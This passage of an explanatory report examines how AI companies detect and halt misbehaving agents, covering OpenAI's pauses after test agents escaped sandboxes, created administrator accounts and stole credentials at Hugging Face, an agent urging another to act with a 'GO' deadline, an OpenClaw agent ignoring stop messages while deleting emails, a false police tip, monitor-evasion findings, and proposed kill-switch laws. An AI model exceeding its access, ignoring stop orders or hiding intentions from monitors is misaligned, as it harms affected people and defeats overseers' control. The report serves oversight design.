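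Before restoring access, OpenAI built a monitor that checks a whole session instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session, and the user can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI then replayed some tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and staff judged everything the new safeguards missed to be minor. OpenAI reported no serious evasion in the weeks after it restored limited access.

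OpenAI doesn't say when staff first noticed the trouble or how long the pause lasted, so outsiders can't tell whether it acted quickly. The pause also couldn't take back what had already got out. OpenAI soon closed the GitHub post, but other people had seen the model's method, and six later record-breaking entries in the same contest cite it.

OpenAI also didn't apply the lesson widely enough. It published its account on July 20, the day its staff blocked all runs of ExploitGym. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Many tests went unmonitored, although the model had escaped to GitHub during one test.

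The second pause was wider and came immediately after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI halted research runs in which its leading models could execute code or reach the internet. It then decided job by job which could resume. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

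This decision was fast partly because OpenAI had made much of it in advance. Under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous abilities, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Staff therefore had to decide only whether Astra might have reached the level, not whether reaching it was worth a delay. OpenAI has not described a comparable rule for the staff who found agents moving through its network on June 27.

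By August 18 OpenAI had completed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, but its largest planned run and many Astra jobs were still on hold. The company wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused parts of AI development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically.

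OpenAI wrote the rules, judged whether Astra met them and decided when to resume, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if its leaders wanted to carry on and somebody else wanted to stop. OpenAI's rivals didn't join the pause. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that pauses alone risks losing more ground to competitors the longer it pauses. Some US lawmakers want to make such decisions less voluntary and were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill that month, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

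### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue directs research at Meta on keeping AI under control, so she should be better prepared than most people to stop an agent. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. OpenClaw had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

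Her real inbox was much larger. The agent had to condense its record of the session to keep working, a process called compaction, and it lost her instruction to wait. It then began deleting emails in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. she messaged it from her phone to ask what was going on. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 (Willison, 2026). The agent kept deleting emails, so she ran to the Mac mini computer hosting it and ended the program there.

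Yue noticed the problem, understood it and decided to stop it within about a minute. It was her own inbox, so she needed nobody's permission. Her messages failed to stop the agent, apparently because they reached it as ordinary conversation, which it could misread or ignore. An emergency stop that meets ISO's standard overrides everything else the machine is doing. Ending the program on the Mac mini had that effect, but she had to be at home to do it, and the agent could have finished the job if she had been away.

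OpenClaw already treated some phrases as stop commands. Its developers soon added more, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The program acts on these only when they are the whole message, presumably so that a request such as "don't stop at the first page" won't halt it. Two of Yue's three commands would now work. The third, "Stop don't do anything", isn't listed in the notes, and a frightened user can't be expected to remember which wording works. A button on the phone that ended the program directly would avoid the problem.

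She called the episode a "rookie mistake", as Ahmed reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026), but it was a reasonable one. The AI had worked well on a small inbox for weeks, which gave her no warning because the failure depended on the size of the task.

### A false police tip that went unnoticed

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Yue had seen her emails being deleted as it happened, but nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip for two months. The company disclosed it in October, along with other unintended actions that its models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the delay unacceptable.

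A stop button would not have helped, because the agent sent the tip in a moment and no one knew there was anything to stop. Preventing it would have required an automatic check before the agent acted. Anthropic has built one for its tests. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks an attempt to escape the test environment before the attempt runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The check also covers agents that unexpectedly reach the internet, but it might not catch an agent that has permission to browse and fills in the wrong form. In October, Anthropic addressed that risk by suspending live internet access for all its internal tests.

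### Recalling GPT-4o, twice

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions as a temporary fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The testers had doubts, but only the results in favour of release were expressed in numbers. Enbridge's operators were in a similar position when they felt that something was wrong but an analyst had an explanation. The recall met little resistance because users got back a model they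 already liked.

Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some because they had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend. Within about a day, the company promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite more protests. This time the company gave two weeks' notice, and most users had already moved to newer models.

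The reversal in 2025 supports Newman's prediction that a shutdown will anger people and that their anger can lead a company to reverse it. But OpenAI was replacing a product and hadn't told users that GPT-4o was dangerous. Customers might accept losing a model more readily if they knew it had broken into another company, as the reader who disagreed with Newman would expect. A company can also reverse a shutdown without protest, as when Microsoft switched Tay back on by mistake in 2016.

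### How long each stop took

Four of these cases have enough public detail to show how long people took to notice and decide, and how long they then took to act.

| Case | From the first sign to the decision | From the decision to the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | About a day after Jassy's warning to the government | About four and a half hours |
| GPT-4o update | About three days after the full release | About a day |
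| Yue's inbox | About a minute | At least two minutes |
| False police tip | Two months | Too late to stop |

Shutting down the two commercial services took less time than deciding to do it. Both companies controlled the service and had an older model to offer instead. The decision had also come from the government or the company's own leaders, whom staff had to obey. None of these cases involved someone like Ines, who would have to stop a colleague's work at night on an 8 per cent chance of danger.

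An emergency with agents could resemble Yue's case more than Anthropic's. Anthropic took one evening to withdraw a product from its customers, which was quick for a worldwide withdrawal. But on July 19, OpenAI's agents had read 956 stored secrets less than three hours after the first alert. A company that took four and a half hours to carry out a decision would have lost those secrets even if it had decided the moment the alert arrived.

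Companies also choose which of their stops to describe. They have little reason to publicise a pause that turned out to be needless, and even less to publicise a warning they ignored without consequences. The table would need both kinds of case to show how long an AI company usually takes to stop a system.

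## What companies and laws require, and how ready organisations say they are

On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff could let a run continue because nobody had proved it was dangerous. OpenAI has since written a rule requiring staff to prove within half an hour that a serious alert is false. A US bill and an EU law would require some AI companies to be able to stop their systems, but neither sets a deadline for stopping them.

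### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The procedure starts with software that monitors the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token, the word or word fragment it produces at each step. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists three more automated layers before people get involved: a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation.

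OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour, who can then end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In August it was also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page within "a short period of time".

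OpenAI also promised a protocol setting out who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system and approve a restart. The protocol will list the behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which the June 27 responders had seen. But OpenAI described the protocol as a future plan, and its August report doesn't name who will hold these powers.

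The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing that parts of training require, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. With monitoring, a job that used $100 million of computing would cost $120 million. In the earlier invented example, an escape would do $500 million of damage, so the monitoring would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of an escape during that job by more than 4 percentage points.

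In August OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face had run without monitoring because, according to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The new rule depends on a model's known abilities, so it could fail in the same way if OpenAI underestimates another model.

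### Making staff prove that an alert is false

The new rule, a default to stop, halts a system unless someone shows in time that it is safe. It makes the most difference when the evidence is unclear, because an unclear alert now pauses a run that would previously have continued.

Suppose Ines receives 100 alerts, 8 of them real, and can prove 80 per cent of the false ones false within half an hour. She clears about 74 and pauses the runs behind the other 26, including all 8 real ones. Nearly a third of her stops are therefore justified, compared with 8 per cent if she had stopped every run immediately. If a stop proves needless, she can point out that the rule required it, which should make it harder to blame her.

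But taking half an hour to investigate can lose more money than it saves. In the earlier example, a needless stop cost $2 million and a real danger did $50 million of damage an hour. Clearing 74 false alarms saves about $148 million, but the 8 real dangers do another $200 million of damage while she investigates. On those figures, waiting more than about 22 minutes would lose more than it saved. If she could pause a run for $100,000 without losing any work, she should pause at once and investigate afterwards. OpenAI's monitor for long sessions already pauses first and leaves the user to resume the session.

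The wording also leaves room for argument about when the time starts, which is how Enbridge's ten-minute rule failed. OpenAI's first half hour starts when a monitor flags the activity, which could be some time after the agents acted. The second seems to start when someone is paged. A company can avoid this argument by having software start the clock.

Staff could also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. The scanning on June 27 was real, but it came from a test of hacking ability. The new rule would have required a pause if "false" means that the reported activity didn't happen, but staff might have given the same advice as before if they counted real activity with an acceptable explanation as a false alarm.

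The rule might not have applied, because OpenAI describes it as part of its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and the alerts of June 27 and July 19 came from cybersecurity tools. The planned protocol is supposed to cover security signals too. Until it does, an alert from these older tools might not trigger any time limit.

### What agents can do in an hour

If each stage takes its full 30 minutes, agents can keep working for an hour after a monitor flags their behaviour. The timeline in OpenAI's report shows how much agents did in less than an hour.

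| Date | What the agents did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform and used it to reach the open internet | 5 minutes |
| June 26 | Obtained an administrator pass for Artifactory and created two administrator accounts | 22 minutes |
| July 11 | Uploaded a booby-trapped file to Hugging Face, read its secret settings and posted the passwords on their message board | 29 minutes |

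All three sequences would have fit within the first half hour, before anyone had to receive an alert. Each also had effects that a pause would not undo. The accounts created on June 26 would have kept working after the run stopped, and by 05:04 on July 11 agents in other runs could read Hugging Face's passwords. A responder who paused one run at 05:35 would still have had to stop the others and warn Hugging Face.

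Agents can also hurry one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that nobody had authorised this. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board and gave it a six-minute deadline.

But an hour can be enough if the monitor catches the preparation. The agents began building the booby-trapped file at 03:12 and uploaded it at 04:35. If a monitor had flagged their reasoning at 03:12 and staff had then used the whole hour, the pause would have come 23 minutes before the upload. The rule therefore depends heavily on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. Forlini notes that research by Anthropic and others has found that they don't always do so. Pachocki said OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training to keep models from learning to hide their intentions.

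### Agents that OpenAI's customers run

OpenAI also monitors agents that other companies build on its models, and it can stop some of them automatically. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that whether it can stop an agent depends on how the customer's program connects to the model. The monitor can block a request if the connection lets it recognise that the request continues an earlier conversation, but otherwise it can only send an alert. The monitoring doesn't cover customers who use Chat Completions, an older and simpler interface, although other safety checks still apply to them.

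The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't hold each action for approval, so an agent may finish deleting a file before the monitor flags the deletion. The guide warns that a stop doesn't undo earlier actions, and that an alert reporting a request as paused means only that OpenAI has registered a block. The customer still has to check whether the agent stopped.

Customers therefore have to carry out several of the seven steps themselves. Their software must stop sending actions and must not automatically retry the blocked task. Someone then has to compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. OpenAI's alert contains only an identification number, which the customer's software must use to fetch the details, and the details sometimes don't include the reason for the alert. A small company that never set up this software might learn of the problem only when its agent stops answering.

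There is no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. This makes an accidental restart less likely, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive. Customers who lose work to false alarms have a reason to choose a connection that the monitor cannot stop.

### Rules at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The safety frameworks that other large developers had published by 2025 mostly concern the slower decision of whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. In its Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, and left executive officers or their delegates to approve deployments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework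 relied on the company's internal governance bodies.

Senior people are the right choice for a decision that rests on weeks of test results and could stop a company from releasing its next product, but they are a poor choice for an emergency in the early hours of a Saturday. A promise by Microsoft's executives to pause development doesn't settle whether an engineer may cancel another team's run before any of them wakes up.

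Anthropic has relied partly on software for emergencies. Its check on test environments stops an attempted escape, then alerts a person. OpenAI's rule for severe alerts is to contact a person first. The automatic stop, which doesn't exist yet, would act only if nobody answered. Anthropic's order is faster, but it works only for behaviour the company can define in advance, such as an attempt to leave a sandbox. A person is more useful when the behaviour is new, as it was when OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes.

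### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has drafted the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would let the US government order a stop. Its main provisions are as follows.

| Question | Provision |
|---|---|
| Which AI systems? | Those developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices |
| Which companies? | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
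| What must they be able to do? | Stop the model from running, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down |
| Who may order a stop? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| How can a company appeal? | To the Secretary within 48 hours, or to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| What are the fines? | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders |

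The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. A covered incident is one in which an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through behaviour that nobody intended, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a loss of control).

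Three of the four don't require harm, so the government would not always have to wait for a disaster, but it would have to conclude that the incident had happened. The stop threshold in the earlier example was a 0.4 per cent chance of danger, and an official who had to be sure would act far later. When there is credible evidence of a risk, Lieu's bill does ask the Secretary to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version.

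An order must be proportionate to the incident, so it wouldn't have to shut down everything. The company must save the model's weights and records, tell users as far as it can, and confirm that it has obeyed. The Secretary must then verify this, for example by inspecting the site. Verification could catch an overlooked checkpoint like OpenAI's.

### Would the bill have applied in 2026?

All four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left their sandboxes, and OpenAI could argue that it continued because the agents were still working on their test tasks. A law about losing control of AI should cover the best-known case of it, so Congress should limit the exception to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

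The bill is a little clearer about unreleased models. It defines a covered system by the cost of the computing, whether or not the company has released it, so OpenAI's prototype would not be exempt just because it was never for sale. OpenAI's other models would probably have made it a covered company, so the government could have had a case for ordering OpenAI to stop the prototype as well.

The June 12 order against Anthropic would have been harder to justify under the bill, because the public evidence doesn't show that Fable 5 had resisted shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or done damage on the required scale. The government could still have used its export powers, as it did.

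### Fines, tests and objections

The bill applies to companies with revenue of at least $500 million. A fine of $20 million a day would add up to that amount in 25 days. The fine would matter less to a company earning $50 million a day from the model, because it would lose more by obeying the order than by paying. The more serious threat to such a company is that the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order.

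The bill does not require companies to test whether their shutdown works. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to publish standards for shutting down a system, but companies would not have to follow them. The bill also forgives a violation that results from a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tests its controls may not discover a defect until the government orders a stop, and could then argue that it had another 30 days. Companies would have a reason to look for defects if the bill required them to test the shutdown every year and forgave only violations caused by defects that a test had revealed.

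The definition of a loss of control may also be too broad. Read literally, it could include an agent that deletes somebody's emails after its owner has told it to wait. An official's response would have to be proportionate, but the official would judge what is proportionate. After the dispute over Fable 5, critics who suspected the government of punishing Anthropic would have reason to worry about giving an administration this much discretion. The bill would require the Secretary to explain each order to Congress, which is some protection that Anthropic didn't have in June. However, an appeal doesn't suspend the order, and a company's petition fails automatically if the Secretary doesn't answer it within five days.

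Another objection is that a control that can cut off every user at once is itself dangerous. A careless official or an attacker who obtained it could disable a service that hospitals or banks relied on. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure but doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

The bill also doesn't regulate decisions inside a company, so it wouldn't give Ines the authority to stop a run or protect her job if she did. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The non-public information it submitted would be exempt from disclosure under public-records laws, so outsiders might never learn how long the staff had waited to act.

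Lieu's text is dated July 13, 2026, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so it wasn't a response to that attack. The spaces for the bill's number and committee are blank. To become law, the bill would have to pass the House and Senate and be signed by the president.

### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a way to stop "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. These people must also be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs that something is wrong and override its output. The article mentions the tendency to trust a machine too much.

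A separate article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight, and so the job of pressing the button, to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This addresses the problem faced by Deepwater Horizon's captain, and by Ines when she needed to wake the head of research. Breaking these requirements can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

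The requirement for a safe state resembles the controlled stop in machine-safety standards. But Article 14 doesn't set a time limit, specify when to press the button or require anyone to practise using it. A company could provide a working button and a trained supervisor and still have nobody willing to stop the system when the chance of danger is 8 per cent.

The law would also have done little about the accidents of July 2026. It generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. An agent that writes software also does not usually count as a high-risk system, even if it could do a great deal of damage.

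Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices and lifts.

### What a company's word is worth

Companies' statements about their own readiness have proved unreliable, even without any obvious wish to mislead. In August 2026 Anthropic said its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. But The Next Web points out that in July Anthropic had disclosed that three Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic may have been thinking of training and not of tests, in which case its statement was narrower than it sounded.

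OpenAI has been more open about what it lacked. In August it was still developing tools that would let responders find tests across the company by type of job, agent or task and halt them "quickly and conclusively". Responders evidently didn't have these tools during the July incident. OpenAI says that by October its monitors covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

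Outsiders have tested part of this system. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, METR describes how two researchers spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring OpenAI had in place on July 21. They found several ways an agent could avoid it. This test is better evidence than a company's description of its own safeguards, but it concerns whether an alert would go off, not whether anybody would act on it.

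Asking people how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system has a similar limitation. Someone who answers "within an hour" is probably thinking of how long the control takes to work, assuming that somebody has already noticed the danger, understood it and agreed to stop. On that assumption, a security manager might honestly answer ten minutes, but the on-call responder, who would have to do all of that at night, might give a very different answer. OpenAI's shutdown in July took ten days from the first alert to the last checkpoint.

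A more useful question would be how long the last shutdown took, from the first alert until someone confirmed that every copy was off. An organisation that has never stopped a system, even for practice, would have to say it doesn't know.

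## Controls and defaults that make stopping easier

OpenAI's 30-minute rule still depends on a person answering the page and acting. Engineers in some other fields have designed controls that stop the machine even if people react badly or don't react at all.

### A switch that stops the robot when the operator panics

People who program a robot from inside its safety fence have to hold an enabling switch, usually built into the teach pendant. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, a manufacturer's guide, explains that the robot can't move when there is no pressure on the switch. A light squeeze to the middle position lets the robot move, and a harder squeeze stops it again. When the operator relaxes after a hard squeeze, the switch returns to its resting position without restarting the robot. Epson's *Enable Switch*, from a robot manual, labels the deepest position "panic".

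A simple dead-man switch isn't enough, because a startled person may clench instead of letting go, and IDEC writes that nobody can predict which will happen. The American robot safety standard requires the third position for the same reason. According to a note in the standard, quoted in *Operation of enabling switches*, tests have shown both reactions.

In *Analysis of human grip strength in physical Human Robot Interaction*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2015) had volunteers guide a powered arm support along a path while a sensor recorded how tightly they held its handle. When the machine suddenly pulled away from the path, the volunteers' grip tightened about 0.2 seconds before they pushed back. At the American speed limit of 25 centimetres a second, a robot arm would travel 5 centimetres in that time. The paper doesn't give the number of volunteers or mention anyone letting go, so it confirms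 the clenching reflex but doesn't show how common it is.

Some operators bypass the switch. ABB sells a version that detects whether a hand or something else, such as an elastic band, is holding it in the middle position.

The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be permission that expires. Its passwords could lapse every 15 minutes unless somebody renewed them, so the agent would lose access if Ines slept through the alert. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar control for AI chips. According to Axios, the chips would run only with a valid licence, so withholding the licence would stop them.

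A person who had to click "renew" every 15 minutes would soon do it without looking, much as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. A script that clicked for them would also defeat the check. It would be better if the passwords renewed automatically, but only while a working monitor was watching the agent. OpenAI's prototype could not have attacked Hugging Face unmonitored under that rule, though a monitor could still have missed the attack.

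### Parachutes that open themselves

Most skydivers carry an automatic opener, which calculates their height and speed from the air pressure. It opens the reserve parachute if they are still falling fast at a dangerously low height, often about 225 metres. According to Sitter's *Malfunction, Malfunction, Malfunction* (2018), a jumper at 2,500 feet (about 760 metres) without an open parachute is about 13 seconds from the ground. At the same speed, a jumper at 225 metres has about four seconds left.

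From 1983 to 1987, failing to open a parachute in time accounted for 40 per cent of skydiving deaths in the United States. In 2017 it accounted for one of 24 deaths, and that jumper had no automatic opener and may have intended to die. In *A Positive Direction*, Crouch reports that 2021 was the sixth year in a row without a death from this cause, so he presumably doesn't count the 2017 case.

Sitter also credits better training and more dependable parachutes, and Crouch credits jumpers for opening their parachutes higher up. A count of rescues is more direct evidence that the openers helped. *2024 ISC Safety Survey Report* (McNulty, 2025) collected figures from 41 countries, which reported that openers saved 58 lives in 2024. Twenty-seven skydivers died that year. If all 58 had also died, there would have been about three times as many deaths. But many countries send estimates, and some of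 the 58 might have saved themselves in the last seconds.

Jumpers' own accounts explain why they hadn't acted. The manufacturer of CYPRES, a brand of opener, counts more than 5,400 lives saved since 1991 and publishes many of the survivors' stories. Some jumpers were unconscious or had dislocated a shoulder. Many others kept trying to open the main parachute when they should have switched to the reserve. One, on their 111th jump, felt twice for a handle that wasn't there, looked over one shoulder for the missing parachute, and began the emergency steps only when an alarm sounded at 600 metres. The steps took longer than in practice, and the opener fired before the jumper had finished. In another account, a student ignored several audible alarms and never reached for the reserve. Better alarms wouldn't have helped him, because he was busy with the wrong solution, like the anaesthesia trainees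 who kept trying to get oxygen from a contaminated pipeline.

Openers have drawbacks too. In one country that McNulty surveyed, they fired 12 times in 2024. Three of the firings saved a life, four happened inside descending aircraft, and five happened while the jumper was already carrying out emergency procedures. Parachutist's *The 2024 Non-Fatal Incident Summary Part Two* describes an opener left in the wrong mode that released the reserve into a main parachute that already had a problem. People have also died with their openers switched off.

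A backup can also make people slower to act. One jumper released a faulty main parachute and then waited for a different automatic device to open the reserve. When it didn't, the opener did, which saved him. Sitter warns against relying on the opener after releasing a parachute, because it won't work until the jumper is again falling at close to full speed.

The parachute opener works well because nobody on an ordinary jump has a good reason to be falling at full speed 225 metres above the ground. An AI company can find a few signals as clear as that, such as a test agent creating an administrator account outside its sandbox, but most suspicious behaviour is harder to classify.

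### Trading halts and the rush to sell

A stock-market circuit breaker stops trading when prices fall by a preset amount, to give investors time to think. In the United States, a market-wide halt usually lasts 15 minutes. Traders who see a halt coming may rush to sell while they still can, and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model in which prices swing much more sharply as the market nears the trigger for a trading halt, which makes a halt more likely. They found support for this in market data. In their model, circuit breakers can still leave investors better off overall.

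China had the worst experience with market circuit breakers. In January 2016 it introduced one that halted trading after a 5 per cent fall, a tighter limit than in America. According to MIT Sloan, it tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

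The American trading halts of March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, seem to have worked better. WFE, an industry group for stock exchanges, found that traders held back just before the four halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. Exchanges have an interest in that conclusion, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reaches a similar one. Prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, but investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest. China's limits on how far a single share's price can move in a day also seem to calm traders, especially when prices are falling, according to *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018).

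Circuit breakers don't always hasten selling. Nobody knows how trading would have gone without the halts, and four American halts in one month and two Chinese ones are a small sample. Still, the Chinese case suggests that a trigger set too close to ordinary price movements can do more harm than good.

AI companies could create their own magnet effect. If a third alert would freeze every test until Monday, researchers might rush to start their jobs after the second and hesitate to report what they had seen. Agents that learned of the rule could also hurry to copy files before the freeze. People have less reason to rush if the pause is short and they know it will save their work. A company can also hide the exact trigger from its agents, though it would have to tell the staff who apply it.

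### What an AI stop control needs

A stop command should not pass through the model. Summer Yue's agent apparently treated her orders to stop as part of the conversation. MuleSoft, the Salesforce company that sells the Agent Kill Switch, says its system stops an agent from outside, without relying on it to obey, but publishes no test results with the claim.

Responders also need a current list of every running copy, including checkpoints like the one OpenAI overlooked in July. People will forget to update a list kept by hand, so it would be safer if the company's computers ran only the models on the list. MuleSoft's product depends on such a list. According to its setup guide, customers must register each agent, and the switch blocks an agent only on the model connections where an administrator has installed it. The name on the block list must match the agent's identity exactly. An agent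 that nobody registered, or one that reaches a model by another route, could keep running.

An emergency shutdown should offer several kinds of stop and save as much work as it safely can. In a product announcement, MuleSoft describes a soft stop, which lets the agent finish what it is doing, and a hard stop, which cuts it off at once. A soft stop suits an agent that is wasting money, but it would suit Ines's agents poorly because the work they were finishing might be the theft. Their control should freeze each agent immediately and keep a copy of its memory, so that a false alarm would set the work back by minutes instead of a night.

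An emergency shutdown should cancel an agent's passwords as well as stop the program. MuleSoft says its switch instantly cancels an agent's access tokens and blocks the credentials it uses. Okta's kill switch has three manual steps, and a tired administrator could forget one, so a single command should do all three. That command should also cancel any passwords the agent has created or stolen, which is harder because the company may not know about them.

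The control must show whether the system has actually stopped. Deepwater Horizon's disconnect panel lit up although its signal never left the panel. If a car's start button works only after a three-second hold, a driver who jabs it gets no useful feedback. A message that reads "stop command sent" also doesn't show whether anything has stopped. Ines needs a count, such as "297 of 300 agents stopped, 3 not responding", based on whether each agent is still using a processor, the network or a password. MuleSoft's audit log records who ordered a stop and when, which is useful to investigators but doesn't give her that count.

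Nobody should be able to restart a stopped AI system by accident. The US workplace safety regulator OSHA describes a technician who cleaned a dirty sensor beside a robot. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the technician. In another case, somebody knocked a power switch while a colleague was servicing a robot, and its arm hit the colleague's hand. OSHA's remedy is lockout, in which workers physically lock the power off during repairs. An AI company could similarly lock a model's files so that neither scheduling software nor another team could restart the model.

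A barrier to restarting makes a false alarm more disruptive, so companies have to choose where to put it. MuleSoft offers a single "Restore" command and promises that it returns the agent to its exact earlier state, but it can't do the same for everything the agent has touched. AgentValet, a much smaller product, deliberately has no button for restarting all agents at once, so customers must reactivate them one by one. An easy restart is reasonable for one paused session that somebody has checked. After a stop affecting hundreds of agents, a second person should have to agree to the restart, because OSHA also lists pressure to resume quickly among the causes of robot accidents.

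### An AI service that hospitals depend on

Shutting down an AI system can harm people who rely on it. Suppose 200 hospitals use an AI service that sorts scans by urgency and has agents that update patients' medication orders. One night, a monitor reports that the agents may be changing doses wrongly.

If the report is true and the company does nothing, 200 patients will suffer serious harm before morning. Cutting off only the agents' access to medication orders would prevent 180 of those injuries, but delayed prescriptions would injure one patient. Shutting down the whole service would prevent all 200, but 12 patients would suffer serious harm because doctors would reach their urgent scans too late. These invented figures give the following expected numbers of injured patients.

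| What the company does | If the report has a 5% chance of being true | If it has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 120 |
| Cuts access to medication orders | 2 | 13 |
| Shuts down the whole service | 12 | 12 |

At a 5 per cent chance of danger, a full shutdown would be worse than doing nothing, while a partial stop would be much better than either. If the company could only shut down fully, it should wait until the chance of danger passed 6 per cent. With a partial stop available, it should use that above about 0.6 per cent and choose a full shutdown only above 55 per cent.

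The partial stop is less attractive if nobody is sure where the fault is. If it would prevent only 100 of the 200 injuries, because the scan-sorting might be faulty too, the company should shut down everything when the probability is above 11 per cent. If the agents had stolen passwords to other hospital systems, blocking one kind of access might achieve very little.

Hospitals can make a full shutdown safer by keeping another way to sort scans. If that reduced the number of patients harmed by a shutdown from 12 to 3, a full shutdown would be better than the original partial one when the chance of a wider fault was above 10 per cent. The company can also cut off the medication orders at once and shut down the rest if the investigation finds a wider fault.

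### Attackers, insiders and the agents themselves

A control that makes stopping easy for Ines also makes it easy for anyone who gets into her account. MuleSoft lets staff trigger its switch from Slack and Microsoft Teams, so an engineer can respond on a Saturday afternoon without finding a special console. An attacker who took over that engineer's chat account might be able to halt the agents at the engineer's company, including any that watch for intruders. An angry employee could also halt them. MuleSoft says its switch keeps a tamper-evident record of who used it, which might deter the employee but probably not an attacker using someone else's name.

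Agents could misuse the control too. In July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring. Agents that found the password to the stop control could switch off the monitor or a rival agent. The control should therefore run on separate computers, with passwords that no agent can reach.

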